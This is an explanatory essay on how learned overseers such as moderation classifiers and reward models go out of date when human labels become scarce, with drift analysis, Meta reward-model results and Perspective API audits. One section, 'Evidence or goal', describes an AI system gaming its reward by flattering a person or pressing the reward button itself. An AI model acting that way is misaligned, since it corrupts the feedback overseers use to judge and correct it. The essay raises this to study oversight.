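# Keeping a learned overseer accurate when human labels become scarce

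## What a learned overseer is and what labels do for it

A learned overseer is a machine-learning model that predicts the verdict a trusted person would give on an item, such as whether a comment should stay up or which of two chatbot answers is better. People build these models because trusted judgment is slow and expensive and there are many items to judge. Online platforms use them to moderate posts, and AI companies use them to train chatbots. In both cases, a person judges a small share of the items and the model predicts the verdicts for the rest.

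But the model still needs judgments after launch, and they tend to become scarcer because the moderator tires of the work or the platform cuts its human review. Votes, clicks, reports and emoji reactions keep arriving in bulk. Whether the model can stay accurate using these signals instead depends a good deal on what the judgments did for it.

Suppose a discussion forum has one moderator, whose taste the forum's owner trusts. The moderator is the *overseer*, the person or panel whose considered verdict counts as correct. The verdict must be considered because a moderator who is tired or rushed will make some decisions they would later take back. The *overseer model* estimates the probability that the moderator would hide a comment, using the comment and whatever the forum has recorded about it. An *explicit label* is the moderator's ruling on a comment they have read. A reader's downvote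 is a *proxy signal*, which is plentiful and easy to collect and may help predict the moderator's decision, but is not a ruling.

Treating one person's verdict as correct is a simplification. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million logged moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, and found that moderators had taken opposing actions in about one case in seven. Many of these disputes were humans undoing crude word filters, such as one for a banned topic that removed a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren". But humans also reversed each other, and the moderator who made the reversal had on average 51 more days of experience than the one they corrected. Alipour and colleagues took the last action as the true verdict, which is convenient and probably right more often than not. *Venire* (2024) presents an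 alternative, a tool whose model predicts how each member of a moderation team would rule and recommends a panel vote when the predictions differ.

### Virtual moderation

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, gave an early and very clean version of the idea. A careful moderator cannot read everything. Readers' votes cover far more ground, but they measure what readers like. Christiano's "virtual moderation" uses the votes to predict the moderator:

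1. The moderator reads a limited number of comments and rules on each.
2. Readers vote on comments, as they do anyway.
3. A model learns, from the comments that have both, how votes go together with rulings.
4. For all the other comments, the model predicts the ruling from the votes.
5. The forum shows or hides each comment according to the prediction.

A bare-bones model shows how this differs from adding up votes. Let vᵢ be +1 if reader i upvoted the comment, −1 if they downvoted it and 0 if they did neither. The model computes

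p = σ(b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ)

where p is the predicted probability that the moderator would hide the comment, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the model to the moderator's rulings sets the constant b and one weight w for each reader. A reader whose downvotes usually land on comments that the moderator hides gets a large negative weight, so that their downvote pushes p up. Someone who votes at random gets a weight near zero. A reader who reliably upvotes rubbish gets a positive weight, and is then just as useful as the reader with good taste.

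Christiano cautioned that the scheme cannot work if the moderator is the only source of signal about what deserves showing. When nobody votes, every v is zero and p = σ(b), which is the same for every comment. The model may have learned that the moderator hides one comment in twenty, but it cannot tell which ones. The scheme could also fail under attack, since someone with enough fake accounts could teach the model a false link between a voting pattern and a ruling.

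The condition was stricter in 2016 than it is now. Christiano expected readers' behaviour to be the main useful signal, because machine learning was not nearly good enough then to judge a comment from its text and writers could learn to game features of the text. Language models have since changed that. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes an earlier test on the rules of 95 Reddit communities, in which proprietary language models performed about as well as human moderators.

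A comment's text and its community's rules are often not enough to predict the moderators' decision. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a community's name, description and rules along with a single comment, and asked for the final decision. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which averages performance over the two possible decisions and is about 0.5 for random guessing on a balanced sample like theirs. The best model scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 where human moderators had disagreed. All six models are well behind those of late 2026, so newer models might score higher. Part of the shortfall would probably remain, because almost 40% of the comments had entered the logs when moderators put a whole thread under review, which a model can't tell from a single comment. The experiment did not test whether votes would supply the missing information.

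Virtual moderation does not depend on a particular algorithm, either. Christiano said that prediction markets, or contractors paid for accuracy, could do the predicting. Whatever the method, the target is the ruling of someone the forum trusts.

### Moderation classifiers and reward models

Most overseer models in use belong to one of two families. The first, *moderation classifiers*, sorts posts into classes such as "allowed" and "violating". For the conventional kind, annotators label thousands of examples under a written policy, and a model is trained on those labels. A newer kind uses a language model with the policy in its instructions, so changing the policy requires no new training set. However, *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model may judge the same post differently on a second run, even with the same instructions.

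Lu and colleagues' own system, built at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, compares a new post with a library of 40,000 past cases and retrieves the 16 most similar. Each retrieved case counts as a vote for its own label if its similarity to the post passes a threshold set for that case. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human. When policy changes, staff relabel cases in the library without changing the models. Lu and colleagues fairly call this "training-free", but it still depends heavily on labels, because someone has to decide how the new policy applies to the old cases.

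*Reward models* are overseers whose scores are used to train another AI system. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of a software agent's behaviour, and used the comparisons to teach agents Atari games and simulated robot movement. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) based a research programme on the same method, which learns a reward function from the user's feedback and then trains the agent to score well on it.

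A recent production example comes from Meta, where Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the training of chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compare two replies to the same message, and a model learns to give each reply a score r such that

probability that annotators prefer A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. Only the gap matters, so no single score counts as "good enough", whereas the forum's model needs a cutoff for hiding comments. A classifier's mistake mostly affects one post, but the next chatbot learns from a reward model's mistakes.

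### Precision, recall and prevalence

Suppose the forum receives 10,000 comments in a week and we know the moderator's considered verdict on each one.

| | Moderator would hide | Moderator would keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hides | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Model keeps | 100 | 9,300 | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of the comments the model hid that were bad, here 400 of 600, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of bad comments that the model caught, 400 of 500, or 80%. *Prevalence* is the share of all comments that are bad, 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 97%, but this makes the model look better than it is, because a model that never hid anything would score 95%.

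Platforms usually weight prevalence by views. Meta's *Sharing results* describes it as an estimate of how often people see violating content, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) defines it as the day's views of violating items divided by the day's views of all items. This figure can differ greatly from the share of items that are violating. If each bad comment in the table drew 20 views and each good one 100, bad comments would make up 5% of comments but only about 1% of views.

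Precision is the easiest of the three to estimate, because the moderator can sample from the pile of hidden comments. Meta's *Precision* describes a sample-based estimate of this kind. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Those figures don't measure recall, since a platform can raise its precision by removing only the most blatant posts and leaving the rest up. To estimate recall, someone has to search the comments the model left alone, where, in the table, the moderator finds one missed comment for every 94 read.

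### What the labels are for

The most obvious use of explicit labels is to train the model. The moderator's rulings set the weights in the formula, so when the rulings stop, the model still reflects the moderator's preferences as of the last day of labelling. Readers who join later have no weight. Worse, the rules may change. Lu and colleagues built a test set of 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which got a different label after a policy change even though their text stayed the same. Readers' votes would reveal such a change only if the readers had also adopted the new rule.

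The forum also uses labels to set the *threshold*, the value of p above which it hides a comment. Suppose the moderator thinks hiding a good comment is three times as bad as leaving a bad one up. Hiding a comment is then worthwhile when p > 3(1 − p), or when p exceeds 0.75. This calculation works only if p matches the moderator's rulings, so that the moderator would hide three in four of the comments scored 0.75. Checking this requires rulings, preferably ones the model wasn't trained on, because a model tends to look more accurate on examples it has already fitted. Lu and colleagues use a separate validation set for this, and choose each case's threshold by weighing recall on violating posts against false alarms on safe ones.

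A threshold can become unsuitable even when the model treats each comment exactly as before. Suppose a spam wave ends and bad comments fall from 500 a week to 100. The model still catches 80% of them and still hides 2.1% of good comments. It now hides 80 bad comments and about 208 good ones, so precision has dropped from 67% to 28%. A few dozen fresh rulings on hidden comments would reveal the problem, but without them the forum would keep hiding mostly good comments.

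The remaining job is *checking*, which means using rulings to measure how often the model is right. When teaching stops, the model becomes outdated, and when threshold-setting stops, the balance of errors drifts. When checking stops, the forum appears to run as before, but its owner no longer knows how well. This makes checking the most tempting job to drop, though dropping it is a poor policy for anyone who has to answer for the results. The largest platforms in the EU must report twice a year, and the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act* lists the accuracy of automated moderation among the things they must include. The best rulings for checking are those on an *audit sample*, a set of items drawn at random from live traffic, including items on which the model has already acted.

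Platforms can hand part of the checking to another model. Meta has started using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. The second model is also an overseer and can go stale in the same way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* warns that language models that label content can drift in behaviour when the model, the content or the policy changes, so they need continuing comparison with human judgment and with "gold sets", items whose correct label people have already settled. Using a chain of models can reduce the number of human labels needed, but people still have to check the last model in the chain.

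### Three places to put a vote

If rulings are scarce but votes are plentiful, the forum can use the votes in several places, and the risk depends on where it uses them.

In virtual moderation, the model takes the votes as input along with the comment and weighs them before the forum acts. The moderator's rulings set the weights, so a misleading kind of vote should end up counting for little, at least while the moderator keeps making rulings. Some forum software instead removes comments based on a raw count. For example, Alipour and colleagues found "removed with 10+ reports" among the reasons for removal in the Reddit logs.

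Votes can also replace rulings as the *training target*. The model then reads a comment and predicts how many downvotes it will draw. This provides a steady supply of training data without any work from the moderator, but the model learns to predict the voters' judgments. If voters downvote unpopular opinions that the moderator would allow, more data makes the model better at predicting votes without bringing it closer to the moderator's rulings. Nie and colleagues trained models of this kind on Meta's chat traffic. Some predicted reactions such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Another predicted whether the user would continue the chat within ten minutes, which is *implicit feedback*, a proxy signal recorded from behaviour without asking anyone for a judgment. The signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, so the team gave the main role to a model trained on annotators' comparisons. It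 kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, and used them to help choose which replies to train on.

The votes can instead serve as an *alarm*, without deciding anything about individual comments. The owner watches an overall figure, such as appeals per hundred hidden comments, and calls in the moderator when it jumps. This is the least demanding use of a proxy, because the proxy only has to change when something goes wrong. It may fail to change if people whose comments are hidden leave the forum without appealing. A signal that is already the training target also makes a poor alarm, because a chatbot that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will keep getting them whether or not its replies are good.

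### Evidence or goal

These uses rest on a distinction that Christiano drew in May 2016, some months before the moderation proposal. If a person presses a reward button when an AI system has behaved well, the system can treat the press either as information about which behaviour is good or as the definition of good behaviour.

As long as behaving well is the only way to get the button pressed, both readings lead to the same actions, and no one can distinguish the readings from a record of past presses. They lead to different actions once the system can take a shortcut, such as flattering the person or pressing the button itself. Taking the shortcut is good behaviour if a press defines good behaviour. But if a press is information about how well the system behaved, one obtained by the shortcut is worthless, because it would have come however badly the system behaved.

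People choose which signal counts as the goal, and they need not choose human judgment. Nie and colleagues state their aim as user engagement, so a reply that keeps someone chatting against their better judgment would count as a success. They could not train on engagement figures directly, so they asked annotators which replies were more engaging. Their project uses annotators' judgment as a proxy for user behaviour, the reverse of the forum's arrangement.

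The forum's owner wants the model to treat votes as evidence of how the moderator would rule. Suppose a crowd from another site downvotes a good comment. A model that treats downvotes as the goal hides the comment. A model that treats them as evidence should discount a sudden rush of downvotes from strangers, but it can learn to do this only from the moderator's rulings on comments that such crowds attacked. If the rulings stop, the model's weights stop changing, and the forum keeps hiding comments according to how the old weights score the votes, even where the moderator would have disagreed.

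## How quickly a frozen overseer model goes out of date

Suppose the forum's moderator stops ruling on comments at the end of June and the owner leaves the model running unchanged, or *frozen*. How well the model does in December depends on what has changed since June. Readers may be writing about new things, bad comments may be rarer, or the moderator may judge some comments differently.

### Three kinds of drift

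Here x is a comment together with everything the moderator can see about it, and y is the verdict, 1 for "hide" and 0 for "keep". P_t(x) is the share of traffic in month t that looks like x, and P_t(y | x) is the probability that the moderator gives x the verdict y that month.

In *covariate shift*, P_t(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a cycling forum that used to discuss road bikes fills up with arguments about electric bikes. The moderator applies the same standards as before, but the model learned from few such arguments and may predict the moderator's decisions badly.

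In *label shift*, P_t(y) changes but P(x | y), the look of the comments in each class, stays the same. The spam wave that ended in the earlier example is a case of this. The spam that remains looks like the old spam, but there is less of it. This matters because the text often leaves the model unsure, and its best guess then depends on how common bad comments are. By Bayes' rule,

odds that this comment is bad = L × odds that any comment is bad

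where L is how many times more often bad comments read like this one than good comments do. When bad comments fall from 500 in 10,000 to 100, the last factor shrinks to about a fifth. A comment that deserved a score of 0.75 during the wave now deserves about 0.37, and the frozen model still gives it 0.75. An owner who can estimate the new rate can correct for this without new rulings.

In *concept drift*, P_t(y | x) changes, so the same comment gets a different verdict. For example, in September the moderator decides to remove jokes about a politician's health, which were previously allowed.

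The line between covariate shift and concept drift depends on what the input x includes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which went from meaning ham to being a political insult. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) provides a lexicon of 19 English words with both a harmless and a derogatory sense, and notes that words like "snowflake" keep their old meaning while also serving as insults. For a model that reads only the words, the right verdict on "what a gammon" has changed, which looks like concept drift. A moderator who sees the date and the thread would call it a new kind of comment under an old rule against insults, which is covariate shift. The difference has some practical importance, because a newer language model may already handle the slang, but it can't apply a rule the moderator made last week unless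 someone gives it the rule.

### Training on the past and testing on what came after

To measure how fast a model ages, the owner needs labelled items with dates on them. The procedure is simple:

1. Sort the items by date and cut them into batches.
2. Train a model on everything up to the end of one batch, then freeze it.
3. Test it on each later batch, and on items from its own period that it did not train on.
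4. Add the next batch, train a new model, and test again.

The result is a table with one row for each model and one column for each batch. Each row shows how one model does as the items get newer, and each column compares older and newer models on the same items. A model may do worse along its row only because the newer items are harder, in which case a freshly trained model would also do badly on them. The gap between older and newer models within a column is the part that fresh labels would recover.

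People often test a classifier by splitting the items at random, but this hides any loss of accuracy over time because the model trains on items from the same weeks as the test items. The procedure also needs a model that stays the same, which an outside service may not provide. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, vary between evaluation periods.

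### Meta's reward models

Nie and colleagues published such a table for the reward models behind Meta's chat characters. Each entry is the percentage of comparisons in which the model and the annotator preferred the same reply. These are "static" comparisons, in which annotators read a finished conversation and judge the last reply.

| Trained on data up to | Batch of 23 Sept 2024 | Batch of 18 Oct | Batch of 18 Nov | Batch of 29 Dec |
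|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sept 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 Oct | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 Nov | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 Dec | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model scored 72.5% on its own batch and 57.2% on a batch dated 25 days later. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model had lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance. Its score barely changed after that, and was 57.5% on the batch from late December.

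On "interactive" comparisons, where annotators chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it comes, the September model started at 60.8% and then scored 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3%, so using it to choose between replies in live chats would have been about as good as choosing at random.

Retraining improved accuracy on the new batch. The October model scored 72.1% on the October batch, 15 points higher than the September model, and lost only a point on the September batch. But it went out of date just as quickly, scoring 55.7% on the November batch. The November model did a little better on the batch that followed it, scoring 61.9% on the December batch. Training on more batches may help a model stay accurate on later ones, but a single figure is weak evidence for that.

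The fall seems to come from covariate shift, meaning that the annotators wanted roughly the same things but were judging new kinds of replies. Nie and colleagues say that they deliberately kept the annotation guidelines consistent and adjusted them only when the product required it. Meanwhile, the chatbot changed a great deal. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, including one that could make images on request and one that offered them unprompted.

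Two other results fit this reading. The December model did well on all the older batches, which would be surprising if annotators had reversed their earlier preferences, since the old and new labels would then have conflicted. In a live test, a chatbot that Meta trained on conversations with its latest version got 10.6% more depth of engagement than one trained on conversations with earlier versions, so the conversations did change enough between versions to affect the chatbot trained on them.

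Still, if the chatbot changed step by step, accuracy should have fallen further with each new version, but nearly all of the loss came at the first later batch. Accuracy may have had little room left to fall. In a separate experiment on comparisons from user traffic, a baseline without any training on that data scored 59% against the verdicts of single annotators. The comparisons were different, so the two scores are only loosely comparable, but the September model's 57% on later batches is about what a model might get with no training on these preferences. Most of what the September model had learned therefore seems to have been specific to its own batch.

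That could include the habits of one chatbot version, the habits of the annotators, or the wording of the questions they answered, which Nie and colleagues say changed along with the product. A model's scores on its own batch may also be somewhat inflated if test comparisons came from the same conversations as training ones. Noisy labels are a less likely explanation. Annotators often disagree about which reply is more engaging, which pulls every score towards 50%, but this should affect a model's own batch as much as the next one.

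The table can't separate these explanations, because the items, the questions and possibly the annotators all changed from one batch to the next. To help separate them, annotators in December could judge a random sample of the September comparisons again, using the December questions. If they agreed with the September verdicts about as often as two annotators agree within the same month, the standard had not changed, and the new replies were the cause.

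### A case where the right answer cannot move

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models as judges that pick the better of two answers to a question. Most of the tests used competition mathematics problems with known solutions, and each pair held one correct and one incorrect answer from the same AI model. This design rules out concept drift because what counts as the right verdict stays fixed however the answers change.

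Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. They tried three judge models with three training methods each, and all nine combinations did worse on the newer answers.

Some of this may reflect difficulty, since a strong model's wrong answer is probably harder to catch than a weak model's. But when judges were compared on the same pairs, which controls for difficulty, those trained on the newer answers beat those trained on the older ones every time, by up to 7.6 points, though one of the training methods gained very little. So newer answers can make a judge outdated even if they are no harder to judge. Some judges were also easy to update. For two of the three models, continuing the old judge's training on newer answers did almost as well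 as training a new one from scratch.

The largest of these gains is about half the 15 points that Meta's October model gained over the September one. The comparison proves little, because taste in chat replies differs greatly from correctness in mathematics, but it leaves open the possibility that something besides the replies also changed at Meta.

Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on problems they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar problems. On a forum, an unseen problem would correspond to a new topic rather than a new way of writing about an old one.

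### Hate speech from year to year

Researchers who study hate speech noticed the problem early, because its vocabulary changes with the news. In *Time of your hate*, Florio, Basile and Patti (2020) found that AlBERTo, a language model for Italian, was highly sensitive to the time between its training posts and its test posts. Franzese and colleagues put the losses in that study at more than 10% to 15% of macro-F1. Florio and colleagues also found that, with a well-chosen time window, AlBERTo did better than a traditional classifier and needed less annotated data. A small recent sample may therefore be more useful than a large old one.

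In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked 20 newer and larger models whether Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 were hateful. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 on harmless posts stayed at about 0.74. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts, but they got better on harmless ones.

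This reflects a change in the posts, which is not quite the same as the model going out of date. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, after the last of the posts, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues did not train it on labels from any particular year, so it was equally up to date for all six years.

Much of the fall is probably due to label shift. One of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, never identified a hateful post and seems to have called everything harmless. A model that does this has a precision of q and a recall of 1 on harmless posts, where q is the share of posts that are harmless, so its F1 on them is 2q/(1 + q). FLAN-T5-small's scores therefore imply that hateful posts made up about 50% of the sample in 2017 and 29% in 2022. F1 on a class tends to drop when the class gets rarer, because there are more posts outside the class to flag by mistake. Even if GPT-4o's error rates had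 stayed the same as in 2017, its F1 would have fallen from 0.76 to about 0.63.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while its rate of false alarms on harmless posts rose from roughly 31% to 36%. It apparently missed no more than before, so it doesn't seem to fit Di Bonaventura and colleagues' suggestion that models fail to recognise newer kinds of hate because they rely on older word associations. That may still be true of some of the 20 models. On a platform using GPT-4o, a growing share of the flagged posts would have been harmless, as precision fell from about 72% to 48%.

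A second experiment in *Hatevolution* comes closer to pure covariate shift. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on 341 sentence pairs in which a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling" replaces one ordinary word without changing the meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. Six models changed their answer on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9%. New words can therefore mislead a model even when nothing else has changed, though the effect is moderate for the best models.

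Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models on four standard hate speech benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled posts. The rankings did not predict which models did best on the yearly Reddit posts. The correlations ran from −0.15 to −0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With so few models, all of the 90% confidence intervals included zero, so the results don't establish that models with better benchmark scores do worse on the Reddit posts. But none of the intervals extended above 0.24, which makes a strong positive relation unlikely. An owner choosing a model would do better to test the candidates on a few hundred recent comments from the forum itself.

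An owner who skips the labels and only watches for changes in the text can miss a rise in the model's errors. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested this approach on Civil Comments, a public collection of comments with toxicity labels. They trained a small language model on earlier comments and tested it on comments from 2017. Their measure of overall change in the text was 0.08, far below their alarm threshold of 0.30, and the share of comments that the model called toxic hardly changed. Yet toxic comments that the model missed rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments, and attacks on people's identity rose by more than 3 points.

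The warning is fair, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In a second test, Xin and colleagues moved a model to a different and deliberately difficult collection. Misses rose by 13 points, but the text measure reached only 0.28, which did not trigger the alarm, so the alarm's threshold was too high. On the 2017 comments, the model caught 84.5% of the toxic ones, close to the 85% they had aimed for when they set the model's threshold on the earlier data. Many of the extra misses may reflect a larger number of toxic comments in the later sample, but checking this would require labels.

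None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. *DriftGuard* used a far smaller model, and GPT-4o is much less capable than current ones. Newer models should handle recent slang better. There is less reason to expect them to handle a change in the overseer, which may not be visible in the text.

### When the overseer changes

The most abrupt change is a new policy. On the Xiaohongshu test set, a frozen model that had matched the old policy perfectly would have scored only 80% under the new one. Nie and colleagues also adjusted their annotation guidelines after version 12 of Meta's chatbot overused emojis. With a new policy, the owner at least knows when the old labels stopped being right, and usually knows which ones to review first.

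People can also change their standards without noticing. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while students who saw a steady mix did not.

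The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It appeared whether the change was gradual or sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. The effect also went beyond colour. As threatening faces became rare, people saw more threat in milder faces, and as unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as ethics reviewers rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

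A moderator may be in a similar position. Suppose the model removes the blatant abuse before anyone sees it, or the abusive users leave. The moderator now sees mostly mild comments, and a sarcastic remark that passed in spring may look like abuse by autumn. Label shift in the queue would then have caused concept drift in the rulings. This drift would also hide the forum's progress, because the moderator would keep finding abuse as their idea of it widened.

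But rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dots finding with a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. People in those studies become more reluctant to say yes, whereas the students judging the dots became more willing.

Feedback seems to determine which effect is stronger. In a large online experiment on images of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that people who were told after each image whether they were right grew more cautious about calling a lesion diseased when disease was rare. Without feedback, that caution disappeared, and a slight tendency in the opposite direction was not statistically significant. *When experience does not promote expertise*, about security staff who check for fake IDs, points out that real screeners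 can't get feedback on every decision, because they wouldn't be needed if someone already knew the answer.

Moderators get lopsided feedback, because users appeal when their comments are hidden but rarely complain when a bad comment stays up. It is hard to say whether this would make moderators stricter or more lenient, and the studies of dots and skin lesions don't settle the question. I would be wary of any correction that assumes either direction.

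Other changes happen within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine labellers in a public image dataset who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session.

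Mou and colleagues write y for the right answer and m for the expert's answer. y follows a fixed distribution P(y | x), while m follows P_t(m | x), which changes with time. On the forum, y is the moderator's considered verdict and m is the ruling they actually gave, perhaps at the end of a long evening. The overseer model trains on m, so if the late rulings are careless, it learns the same carelessness, and checking it against more late rulings won't reveal the problem.

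Mou and colleagues' system uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether the expert or the model should handle the next item. They tested it on about 25,000 tweets in a hate speech task with simulated experts. In one version the experts' accuracy fell steadily over ten tweets, in another it rose and then fell, and in a third it improved with practice. Taking time into account raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 1.35 points over a system that ignored it. Mou and colleagues chose the curves so that the expert would be more accurate at some times and the model at others, which gave their method room to improve on the system that ignored time. The test shows that the method can follow a tiring expert, but not that moderators tire in this way.

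The evidence from images is somewhat better. Mou and colleagues replayed the real answers of three annotators, and accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The method also needs someone to verify at least some of the expert's answers, and it isn't obvious who could do this on a forum with a single trusted moderator.

The owner could slip a few old comments back into the queue, unmarked, and compare the new rulings with the old ones. Where they differ, the moderator looks at the comment again on another day, when rested, and says which ruling they stand by. If it is the new one, the standard has moved, and the owner should retrain the model on the recent rulings and drop the old ones that conflict. If it is the old one, the recent rulings are faulty, and retraining on them would make the model worse.

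## What audits of deployed moderation classifiers have found

Outside auditors usually can't see a classifier's training data or code, but they can send it comments and compare its scores with human verdicts. The results depend heavily on which comments they send and whose verdicts they treat as correct, so two careful audits of the same classifier can disagree.

### Perspective API

The best-documented case is Perspective, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. By 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, some from the comment sections of the *New York Times*. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and there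 is less demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw will not help users migrate, so a forum that relies on Perspective needs a new model and threshold by then.

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, compared Perspective's scores with the opinions of 17,280 Americans, who rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They aimed for five ratings per comment and counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". By this standard, 51% of the comments that Perspective scored 0.9 or higher were toxic, and only 37% of those it scored between 0.8 and 0.9. (A caption in the paper has 45% for the first figure, but the table and the text both have 51%.) Low scores were much more reliable, and the raters found 98% of comments scored below 0.1 harmless.

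This looks as if Perspective is wrong half the time when it is most confident, but much of the gap could come from the way Jigsaw scales the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, explain that Jigsaw normalises them against a collection in which half the comments are toxic. If the scaling is accurate, toxic comments in that collection are nine times as likely as harmless ones to score about 0.9. The rule used earlier for label shift then gives

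odds that this comment is toxic = 9 × odds that any comment is toxic

On a site where one comment in ten is toxic, this is 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even odds. Kumar and colleagues deliberately oversampled high-scoring comments, so their sample can't show how common toxic comments were on the three sites. But one in ten is not a far-fetched guess for a mix that includes 4chan. At that rate, a moderator who read a score of 0.9 as "nine chances in ten" would be wrong even if the model worked as designed.

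The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as toxic. Kumar and colleagues examined the 100 comments where Perspective's score was furthest above the raters' and found that 82% contained profanity that the raters didn't mind, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Among the 100 where it was furthest below, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. The raters also disagreed with each other at least somewhat on 85% of the comments. They had no written policy and couldn't see the conversation, so their median opinion is a rather arbitrary standard, and a forum's moderator might side with Perspective in many of these cases.

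A forum can partly correct for this by choosing its own threshold. Kumar and colleagues picked the best threshold for each rater and got an average accuracy of 68%, compared with 37% using one threshold for everyone. The gain is probably inflated, because each rater had rated only about 20 comments and the researchers seem to have tested the thresholds on the same ratings they used to choose them. The single threshold was also a poor baseline, because it was low enough to flag most comments.

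In a much smaller test, Kumar and colleagues posted 200 of the comments by hand to an Instagram account with no audience. Instagram's classifier, which warns users before they post something abusive, flagged 41 of the 150 most toxic comments and none of the 50 harmless ones. Instagram had apparently accepted low recall to avoid bothering innocent users, which is a defensible choice for a warning.

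Perspective's scores also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 text fragments in February 2023 that Perspective had first scored by September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% drop, but their counts give 46%. About 10,000 fragments went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Because the texts were identical, the model must have changed. Jigsaw had warned users that it could not announce every update.

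Some of the drop may come from how the collection's makers chose the fragments. They took equal numbers from four ranges of Perspective's score, so the collection held far more high-scoring fragments than ordinary writing does. Some of those had probably scored high by a fluke of the old version, and any new version would have scored them lower, even if it was just as strict overall. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the top range shrank from about 25,000 fragments to 5,228.

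Pozzobon and colleagues had no human verdicts, so they couldn't tell which version was more accurate. The newer one may well have been, since Jigsaw's early tests had found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. But a forum that had set its threshold in 2020 and kept it would have hidden far fewer comments of the same kind in 2023, without anyone deciding on the change. Retraining can keep a model up to date, but the forum still needs new human verdicts to reset the threshold afterwards.

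The change also affected researchers who used Perspective to measure toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. On HELM's main toxicity measure, 24 of the models changed rank, and one moved from 35th place to 23rd.

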